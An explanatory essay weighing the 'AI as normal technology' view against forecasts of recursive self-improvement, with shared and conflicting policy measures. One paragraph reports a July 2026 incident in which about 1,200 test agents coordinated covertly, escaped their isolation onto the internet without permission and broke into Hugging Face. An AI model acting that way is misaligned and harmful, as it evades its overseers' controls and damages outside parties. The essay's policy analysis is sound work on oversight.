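Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform society but doubt that it will do so suddenly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Factories got little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganized the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, because people have to find uses for it, test them and change their habits.

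They think governments cannot base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, since these are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. Relying on a few models would also create shared weaknesses, much as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

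Chan and colleagues call for urgent preparation, partly because AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, it might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues also fear that people could lose the expertise to oversee AI research once they stop doing it, and that whoever controls the best systems could overpower rival states or their own country's institutions.

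The AI Futures Project calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They add that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it, so the speed of development matters less.

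The reply is strong where progress depends on clinical trials or new factories, but weaker on security, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from each other. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during internal testing, before any customer could use the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that stricter isolation is the kind of outside limit they recommend. But that isolation has to be in place while developers are still building the system.

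Kapoor and Narayanan have since given self-improvement more weight. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organization that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think institutions will limit how fast society changes. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

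### Shared policies and real conflicts

Some policies make sense under either view. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists "no regret" measures that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

Chan and colleagues propose several measures of this kind. Companies would disclose how far they have automated their research, how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, and any incidents involving internal systems. Outside evaluators might test new models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments would write emergency plans and pay for better medical defences against biological attacks.

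The two sides also at least partly agree about research that AI does with no people involved. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that this closed loop is a better target for regulation than how much computation a company uses. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with members of the AI Futures Project, Kapoor (2025) supports preventing self-improvement that nobody monitors.

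| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If an explosion is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated research, with outside audits | For: they replace speculation with evidence | For: they could reveal an explosion as it begins |
| Defences against biological and cyber attacks | For: they work whether or not the attacker uses AI | For: they take years to build |
| Human oversight of self-improving AI | For: it keeps people in control | For: it could slow or stop the loop |
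| Limits on how fast capabilities may rise | Against: they delay benefits and may protect the largest companies | For: they give society time to adapt |
| Open release of powerful models | For: it spreads defences and prevents concentrated power | Against: it makes limits much harder to enforce |

The views conflict in the last two rows. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider capping how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period, and to develop ways of pausing particular research in data centres. They recognize that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except a favourite. They also say that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But a cap works only if inspectors can find everyone able to exceed it, and that gets harder as powerful models spread.

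Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. Being ready to change course is reasonable for most policies, since a government can lift a cap that proves unnecessary or tighten a reporting rule that proves too weak. But it works badly for open release, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.
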